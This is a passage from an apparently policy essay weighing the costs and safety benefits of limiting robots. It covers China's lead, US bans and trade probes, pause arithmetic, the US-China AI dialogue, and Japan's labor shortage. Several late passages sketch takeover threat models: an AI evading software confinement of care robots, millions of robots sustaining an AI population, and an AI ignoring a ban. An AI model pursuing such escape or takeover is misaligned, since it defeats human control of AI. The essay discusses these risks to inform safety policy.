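| Germany | 25,000 | −8% | 300 |

Relative to its population, China installs slightly fewer robots than Germany or Japan and less than half as many as South Korea. Its lead in total installations comes mainly from the size of its industry. The US would have to install nine times as many robots a year to match China's total.

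The International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports that Chinese metal and machinery firms installed 44 percent more robots than the year before. These firms make equipment for other factories, including the machine tools that, in Binder's model, would be scarce at the start of an industrial explosion. But the federation expects China's robot installations to grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029. Even growth of 10 percent a year, which would bring installations to about 520,000 in 2029, is far slower than doubling every year.

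### Xiaomi's lights-out phone factory

China's best-known lights-out factory makes phones for the electronics company Xiaomi in Changping, a district of Beijing. Xiaomi says the plant can make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds, and can run around the clock in the dark. The company claims complete automation only for "key processes", so people may still do some of the other work.

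Greg Jackson, who runs the British energy company Octopus, told The Telegraph in 2025 about touring a dark phone factory in China, which may or may not have been Xiaomi's. He saw no workers on the manufacturing side, but a few people were there to keep the plant working. They would have considerable leverage if nobody could replace them quickly. A phone factory also relies on suppliers for its screens, chips and batteries, so it can't sustain itself, however few people work there.

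### State support for humanoid robots

China leads the market for humanoids by an even wider margin. According to TechNode, Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. About four-fifths of the humanoids installed in 2025 were in China.

The government planned for this. In November 2023 the industry ministry called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. It expected them to become as transformative as computers, smartphones and electric cars. In March 2025 the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced a state-backed venture fund meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research toward physical uses, with robots as main drivers of growth, according to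 the International Federation of Robotics.

In November 2025 the planning agency said China had more than 150 humanoid makers and warned against a flood of nearly identical products. Even if those companies had made all 18,000 humanoids that IDC counted worldwide that year, they would have averaged at most about 120 each. The agency was worried about wasteful, duplicated investment, and its warning could speed up production if the weakest companies closed and the rest made robots in larger numbers.

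### What slows automation within China

Chinese officials also have to worry about unemployment. The official jobless rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9 percent in August 2025. The International Federation of Robotics says that China has a labor shortage because its population is aging. Both can be true if unemployed graduates are looking for office jobs while the vacancies are on assembly lines.

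Chinese labor law makes it more expensive to replace workers with AI. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025, a company switched to AI and dismissed a man who had collected map data by hand. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt the technology, so it couldn't claim that circumstances beyond its control had ended the job. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about a technology worker who had refused a lower-paid post.

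A worker who is unlawfully dismissed can usually claim two months' pay for each year of service, twice the normal severance. For a worker with ten years of service, the employer pays an extra ten months' pay. This works like a one-time tax on replacing existing staff, and a new lights-out factory avoids it because it has no staff to dismiss.

Restrictions on driverless taxis are closer to a pace limit. Chinese cities allow the taxis only with permits and in approved areas, so officials can control how fast their numbers grow. Because its drivers were losing income, a taxi company in Wuhan asked the city in 2024 to restrict the driverless taxis run by Baidu, a Chinese technology company. But each city decides for itself, and a company that meets resistance in one can expand in another, much as Aurora took its trucks to Texas.

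### The American response to Chinese robots

The US government treats foreign robots as a security threat while trying to build a domestic robot industry. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots, from the American market. The ban depends on where a robot is made, regardless of who makes it, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* reports that the FCC said robots could gather data for foreign spies or be taken over remotely.

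Members of Congress had already proposed similar measures:

- **The American Security Robotics Act** would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from China and other adversaries, with exceptions for research and some security work. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* notes that consumers and private companies could still buy them.
- **The GUARD Act** would require security reviews of humanoid and four-legged robots from the same countries. Robots that nobody had reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026).
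- **A bill that passed the House in July** would ban the US military from using Chinese robots, as Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reported.

A trade investigation covered a much wider range of machines. On October 28 President Trump found that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. He ordered talks with trading partners rather than immediate tariffs, with an update due by about April 26, 2027. After that, he could set tariffs or quotas. He may also subsidize American production, according to Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026).

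Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura write in Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) that the US still has no coherent national robotics strategy. A bill in Congress would create a commission on robotics. Most robotics funding comes from the military, which has requested $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027. Rumley and Okamura point out that military funding doesn't extend to the commercial production that civilian industry needs.

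These measures may slow American robotics for a while, though that is not their purpose. Many US startups and university laboratories use cheap Chinese robots for research, according to NDTV Profit's *How Trump's Ban On Cheap Chinese Humanoids May Stunt US Robotics*. The article reports that a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree costs about $4,600, while a comparable American one costs nearly $278,000.

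The FCC's ban also shows how a government could restrict robots for safety reasons, and where it would fall short. Regulators can keep a new model off the market without finding every robot already in use. But older models can stay on sale, and manufacturers may send them certain software updates until at least 2029. If Cotra is right that software is the main limit on robots, an older robot with new software could be as dangerous as a new model.

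A quota would be easiest to enforce while the US imports most of its robots, because customs officers could count them as they arrived. If Trump's policy succeeds in moving production to the US, inspectors would have to count robots in domestic factories instead.

### Why a country acting alone might fall behind

Binder compares countries to American states. If one state banned robots, builders would go to a neighboring state, which would collect the profits. Similarly, if the US gave up automation and China did not, Binder expects China to gain a vastly larger industrial base. An automated economy would need no workers to make its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so even a country with a small population could become a great military power.

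In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to build AGI but still win the industrial race. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt this, because the Soviet Union remained a military rival of the US for decades with an economy perhaps half as large. Nuclear weapons might still protect a country that fell behind, unless its rival used its larger industry to build an effective defense against them.

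Binder adds that an agreement between the US and China would not be enough, since they would also have to keep robots and advanced AI out of every other country. Binder argues that some government would allow them, because it could become far richer within a few years by doing so.

However, a small country that said yes would take time to become dangerous. If its industry were 1 percent as large as that of the countries holding back, it would need almost seven doublings to catch up. That would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, and growth starts more slowly in Binder's own model. The five countries in the table above also install about four-fifths of the world's new robots, so an agreement among them could cut off much of the supply. Binder's argument is much stronger for the US and China, since either could pull ahead before anyone had time to respond.

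### What a two-year pause would cost

A country with a head start could afford to wait for a while. Suppose two countries begin with equally large industries, and output doubles every year once automation starts. The leader starts two years before the follower, so it produces 2² = 4 times as much. If the leader then pauses for p years while the follower keeps growing, it ends up with

2^(2 − p)

times the follower's output. A two-year pause gives 2⁰ = 1, which leaves the two countries level. If both then grow at the same speed, they stay level.

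| Length of pause | Leader's output compared with the follower's | If the follower's industry began twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | Equal |
| 2 years | Equal | Half |
| 3 years | Half | A quarter |
| 5 years | An eighth | A sixteenth |

The last column is closer to the US situation, because China's manufacturing sector is already much larger. A two-year American head start would then allow a pause of only about one year. A leader could also slow down without stopping. If both industries started at the same size, and the leader doubled its output every two years while the follower doubled every year, a two-year lead would last four years.

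A country falls less far behind if it pauses at the beginning, when growth is slow. Suppose two equal countries could start together, but one waited two years. If electricity output grew as slowly as in Binder's model of the transition, the country that waited would have about 29 percent less electricity than the other after four years and half as much after six. Once both were doubling their output every year, it would have a quarter as much. Before the gap became large, it would have a year or two to see whether its rival would wait too.

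The US has the most capable AI models and China makes most of the robots, but the example assumes that one country leads in everything automation needs. An American limit on robots would hold back the country already behind in robotics. China has more room to slow down, but its government is subsidizing robots instead.

### Slowing a rival

A country that paused could try to slow its rivals by refusing to sell them parts or chips. Foreign companies supplied 45 percent of the robots that China installed in 2025. If they had all stopped selling to China and nobody had replaced them, China would still have installed 195,000 robots, five times as many as the US. Chinese makers increased their domestic installations by 15 percent that year. At that rate, they would need a little over four years to replace the foreign robots.

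An embargo could hurt more than this if it also covered foreign parts inside Chinese-made robots, but Japan and Europe would have to give up one of their largest markets. Some foreign suppliers also build robots in China, where the government could try to keep those factories running.

China could retaliate with its own controls on parts. The supply chain for an earlier version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost nearly three times as much without China, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited in Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid*. A mutual embargo might slow both countries, which supporters of a pace limit would welcome, but it would also push each to build its own complete robot industry.

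The US has more power over chips. On November 16 it tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. The new rules require licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempt companies headquartered in the US, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump has since said he wants China to get only older chips, while acknowledging that China makes its own.

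Chip controls probably slow Chinese AI more than they slow Chinese robots, because robot developers there seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. China's many factories are good places to collect that data.

### Limits that one country could afford

The competition argument applies mainly to rules that slow a whole economy, and narrower rules can be cheap enough for one country to adopt alone. For example, requiring licensed operators at data centers would cost too little to make a country lose an industrial race, although a few owners might move their data centers abroad to avoid being shut down.

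If a country adopted a broader staffing rule that reserved 5 percent of all tasks for people, a rival without the rule would also gain little ground for roughly the first four years. The country would then run short of workers, and the gap would widen every year.

Another option is to ban only plants that can reproduce themselves. No such plant exists yet. The closest examples are factories where robots help build robots, such as the one the Swiss company ABB opened in Shanghai in 2022, but these still rely on human staff and outside suppliers. A ban would therefore have no economic cost today, but the cost would become very high once such plants were possible, because they would let output double every year.

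A country could still benefit from adopting the ban on self-replicating plants early and asking others to join while they had little to lose. American railroads were in that position when they accepted firemen on diesel locomotives. The ban would face more pressure than the firemen's rule did, because a government that broke it could gain military power as well as money.

### Where the US-China dialogue stands

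Restraint would be much easier to sustain if both governments feared losing control of AI. Xi Jinping told Trump at their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But a government that fears uncontrolled AI may still want robots that follow orders, especially if it also fears strikes by human workers.

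The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on what Trump calls super intelligence and to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the channel was being established. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command," according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

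After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would require or when they would take effect, according to KJZZ.

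None of the announced terms limits industrial robots, automated factories or data-center construction. The military principle might cover armed robots, but the principle would still allow an AI to run an entire weapons factory, as long as people decided when to use the weapons. At the same press conference, Trump said he would keep pushing for more data centers in the US and would not let American companies build them abroad.

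The two governments could add robots to their dialogue without either accepting a limit. They could agree to use the incident channel when someone hijacks a large number of robots, or when robots keep working after an order to stop. They could also exchange figures on how many humanoids each country has and where those robots work. China has a platform that can give each humanoid an identity, and the FCC has records of the models it has approved, though not of how many robots are in use. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

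## The cost of restraint in aging, labor-short economies

A limit on robots would cost more in a country that is short of workers, such as Japan. Japan's population fell by 2.5 percent in the five years to October 2025, to 123 million, according to Human Resources Online's *Japan records population drop of over 3mn in five years*. FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* puts the working-age population (15 to 64) at about 73.5 million in 2025.

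### How many workers Japan could lack

Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* forecasts a shortage of 3.4 million workers in 2030 and 11 million in 2040. The institute, which belongs to a recruitment company, expects the labor supply to fall from 65.9 million in 2022 to 57.7 million in 2040. It expects demand for workers to hardly change, because older people will still need care, medical treatment and deliveries.

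| Type of work | Workers needed in 2040 | Shortage | Share of posts unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, including drivers and warehouse staff | 4.13 million | 998,000 | 24% |
| Construction | 2.99 million | 657,000 | 22% |
| Care | 2.30 million | 580,000 | 25% |
| Manufacturing | 8.45 million | 1,124,000 | 13% |

The forecast for care is close to the government's estimate of a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040, which Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) cite in *Robots and labor in the service sector*.

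The institute assumes that the economy will barely grow, so faster growth would make the shortage worse than it projects. It also assumes that workers will keep moving between occupations as they did from 2015 to 2020. Its population figures come from a 2017 projection that put the working-age population at 71.7 million in 2025, almost 2 million too low.

Other forecasts have been further off. Fleming (2019) reported in *Japan's workforce will be 20% smaller by 2040* that Japan's labor ministry expected just 60.8 million workers in 2025. The country already had 67.5 million in 2023, largely because more women and older people had taken jobs. Jiji Press' *Japan Labor Shortage Seen Expanding to 3.84 M. Workers in 2035* describes a rival forecast in which the number of workers keeps rising but each works fewer hours. Its projected shortage of 3.84 million workers in 2035 is a little over half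 the Recruit Works Institute's figure for that year.

### Whether aging countries turn to robots

Aging countries install more industrial robots. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring aging by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. When that ratio rose by 10 percentage points, a country added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers; the average increase over the period was 3. Aging alone explained about 35 percent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. The result was similar when aging was predicted from past birth rates, which makes it unlikely that robots caused the aging or that migration explains the link.

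In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1, Japan 13.8 and the United States 8.4. To explain the differences, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so their wages rise when they become scarce. Firms then replace them wherever a machine can do the task for less. Such wage increases would weaken a robot tax in an aging country, since a 20 percent rise would roughly cancel a 20 percent tax on the cost of robot labor.

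However, aging is a poor predictor of year-to-year changes in robot installations. Installations fell in Japan, Germany and South Korea in 2025, although all three countries were still aging. And the link Acemoglu and Restrepo found is for industry, not for services such as care.

### What robots have done in nursing homes

The best evidence on care robots comes from Japan. Eggleston, Iizuka and their coauthors studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, when 26 percent used robots. Most of these robots were monitoring devices that tell staff when a resident has fallen or got out of bed. Others help staff lift people or help residents move and bathe.

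Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in ways that also affect staffing, so the researchers relied on large differences in how many robots prefectures planned to subsidize. They estimated that adopting robots gave a home 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses. Managers were also about 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem.

These effects are surprisingly large for machines that mostly monitor beds. A simple comparison found only 4 percent more care workers in homes with robots than in homes without them, a difference that could be due to chance. All of the estimated gain was in part-time and other non-regular staff, and the survey didn't record hours, so residents may not have received any more care. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found that regular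 nurses earned less per month after the homes they worked in adopted robots.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found a smaller effect in a second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, which used their own surveys from 2020 and 2022. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, homes that doubled their monitoring robots had about 3 percent more caregivers, or 1.2 people each. Homes with more robots used restraints less often and had fewer cases of bed sores, but those with robots that help residents move had more falls. These are correlations and don't prove that the robots caused the differences.

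If doubling the number of monitoring robots in every care home kept 3 percent more people in care work, Japan would have about 50,000 more care workers in 2040, or 9 percent of the shortage forecast by the Recruit Works Institute. The gain would be smaller if some of those workers only moved from one home to another.

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried a lifting robot, a robot seal and a humanoid called Pepper. He told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that the machines created work for staff, who had to clean, store, update and move them, which took time from residents. More than 80 percent of the care workers reported back pain, yet they rejected the lifting robot, partly because moving someone "like a piece of luggage" felt disrespectful. The home eventually adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

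Wright studied one home, so his findings may not be typical. When Eggleston and her coauthors surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, over 85 percent agreed that lifting robots reduce physical strain, though managers don't have to use the robots themselves.

General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. In 2025 researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated AIREC, a humanoid that can roll a person onto their side. They hoped to have it ready for care homes by about 2030. Even in factories and warehouses, where robots don't have to handle frail people, Counterpoint still considered humanoids a proof of concept in 2026.

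### What a five-year delay would cost in care

A rough estimate of the cost of delay is

cost = N × s × v × T

where N is the number of unfilled posts, s the share that robots could fill, v the value of a worker's output each year and T the length of the delay in years.

For Japanese care, N is the government's figure of 570,000. Care workers earned 965 yen an hour in 2017, or about 2 million yen for a 2,000-hour year. That is a reasonable low value for v. The high value is 4 million yen, because pay has risen since then and care may be worth more to families than it costs. The table assumes a five-year delay.

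| Share of posts robots could fill | Low value of work | High value of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57 billion yen | 114 billion yen |
| 10% | 570 billion yen | 1.1 trillion yen |
| 50% | 2.9 trillion yen | 5.7 trillion yen |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest, mostly because raising the share from 1 to 50 percent multiplies the cost by 50. Doubling the value of the work only doubles the cost. The nursing-home studies suggest a share below 10 percent for the machines sold so far. A share of 50 percent would require robots that can wash, dress and feed people.

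Even 5.7 trillion yen over five years is about 0.2 percent of Japan's economic output in that time. The table also leaves out the cost of the robots. A robot that cost 2 million yen a year and replaced one worker would save nothing in the low case. The Recruit Works Institute expects only 210,000 unfilled care posts in 2030, so an early delay would cost much less than a later one.

But families in Japan already provide most elder care without pay. If someone gives up an average job to look after a parent, the economy loses far more than a care worker's wage. The formula also values care at what people pay for it, which seems too low for someone who can't get out of bed without help.

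The cost to the whole economy could be much larger. The average Japanese worker produces about 9 million yen a year. If robots could fill 10 percent of the 11 million jobs that the institute expects to be vacant in 2040, a ban would cost about 10 trillion yen a year, or 1.6 percent of output. If they could fill 50 percent, it would cost about 8 percent of output.

### Injuries, housing and road deaths

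Holding back robots also leaves people in jobs that injure them, such as dock work and care work. In a Japanese government survey, 14 percent of people who had left care work gave back pain as a reason.

Robots could also make housing cheaper. If labor made up 40 percent of the cost of building a house and robots did half of that work at half the price, the house would cost 10 percent less to build. Buyers would save a smaller percentage where land is expensive.

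The best-measured benefit of automation is the safety of driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by employees of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers.

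Independent researchers have also found large reductions. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. There were 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police overall, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes a human driver would have reported.

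Human-driven cars are also getting safer, so any harm from delaying driverless cars depends on how they compare with those newer models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of cars with modern safety technology.

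Nobody can yet say how many deaths driverless cars prevent. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 220 million miles that Waymo had covered by March 2026, too few for a reliable comparison. But if driverless cars took over a tenth of American driving and halved the death rate, they would save about 2,100 lives a year. A five-year delay would then result in more than 10,000 additional deaths.

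A limit on general-purpose robots wouldn't have to cause those deaths. A driverless car has no hands, so it can't replace a computer server or repair a power line, and RAND's three-part test would not cover it. A rule requiring a human driver in every vehicle would cover driverless cars, and supporters of that rule would have to justify the resulting deaths.

### Other ways to fill the gap

*Boosting Japan's Supply Capacity* (Sueyoshi, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) argues that Japan needs more domestic labor, more foreign workers and higher productivity. Of these, only higher productivity depends on machines.

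Japan already uses immigration to ease its labor shortage. The Japan Times (2024) reports that a state-backed research institute expects 5.91 million foreign workers in 2040, almost 1 million fewer than the government needs to meet its growth target. Foreign workers can also be hard to keep, and many of the foreign nurses who passed Japan's licensing exam between 2008 and 2019 later left. Other aging countries will compete for the same people, including South Korea, which expects a substantial shortage of care workers by 2028.

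Immigration can also reduce the demand for robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study that found American farms adopted mechanical harvesters after the government excluded temporary Mexican farmworkers. A country that limited robots would probably face pressure to admit more migrants.

Higher pay would help too. In 2017 Japanese care workers earned 7 percent more than the average minimum wage. To fill every care post in 2040, Japan would need about a third more care workers than the Recruit Works Institute expects it to have. If each 1 percent rise in pay attracted 1 percent more workers, pay would have to rise by about a third. Giving that raise to 2.3 million people who each earn 2 million yen a year would cost about 1.5 trillion yen a year.

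That is more than the yearly cost of delay in the highest case above. But most of the money would go to existing care workers, so it would be a transfer rather than a loss to the country. The government sets nursing home prices, so homes couldn't simply charge residents more, and the money would have to come largely from taxes and insurance premiums. Higher pay in care could also draw workers away from driving and construction, worsening the shortages there.

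A broad staffing rule would have the same problem, because every person it kept in a factory would be unavailable for care. A rule for data centers would require far fewer people. At 20 licensed operators per site, 500 sites would need 10,000 people, or 0.1 percent of the forecast shortage.

### Exempting care

Lawmakers could limit robots in industry but allow them in care. This would remove the most sympathetic objection to a limit, but only a small part of its economic cost. Care accounts for about 5 percent of Japan's forecast shortage of 11 million workers. Exempting transport and construction as well would raise the share of the shortage covered to 20 percent. But workers in those sectors also build data centers and deliver their parts, so letting robots replace them would give up much of the leverage the limit was meant to protect.

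The loss of safety would depend on which machines the law exempted. Bed monitors, lifting aids and robot vacuum cleaners can't maintain a power station, so exempting them would sacrifice almost no safety. Nearly all the evidence that robots help in nursing homes is about simple machines like these.

General-purpose care robots would be much riskier. Filling half of Japan's vacant care posts with one robot each would take about 290,000 robots, nearly six times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expects makers to ship worldwide in 2026. Japan has about 4 percent of the world's people over 65, so if every country used care robots at the same rate per older person, there would be about 7 million. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people and millions of robots could keep an AI population running, so care robots alone might provide enough robots to do it.

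Care robots would also produce the training data that robot developers lack. A robot that learned to button a shirt or change a sheet would have some of the skills it needs to handle cables. Software that confined a care robot to its nursing home might not stop an AI that controlled the robot.

Banning only self-reproducing factories would cost nothing today, and robots could still fill jobs in every sector. But the number of robots could then grow as fast as factories with human workers could build them. If robots filled half of the 11 million jobs, at one robot per job, Japan alone would have 5.5 million robots. An AI or an owner with that many capable robots could ignore the ban.

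The economic cost and safety benefit of limiting robots both depend heavily on what the robots can do. While robots can fill only 1 percent of Japan's vacant care posts, banning them costs the country very little but also prevents little danger. A robot that could fill half of those posts would be far more valuable and could probably do much of a data-center technician's work.

A quota for care could therefore start small and grow as governments learned to keep the robots secure. Under Plan A's auctions, data centers and factories could easily outbid nursing homes. Governments would have to reserve affordable permits for nursing homes and ban the homes from reselling them.
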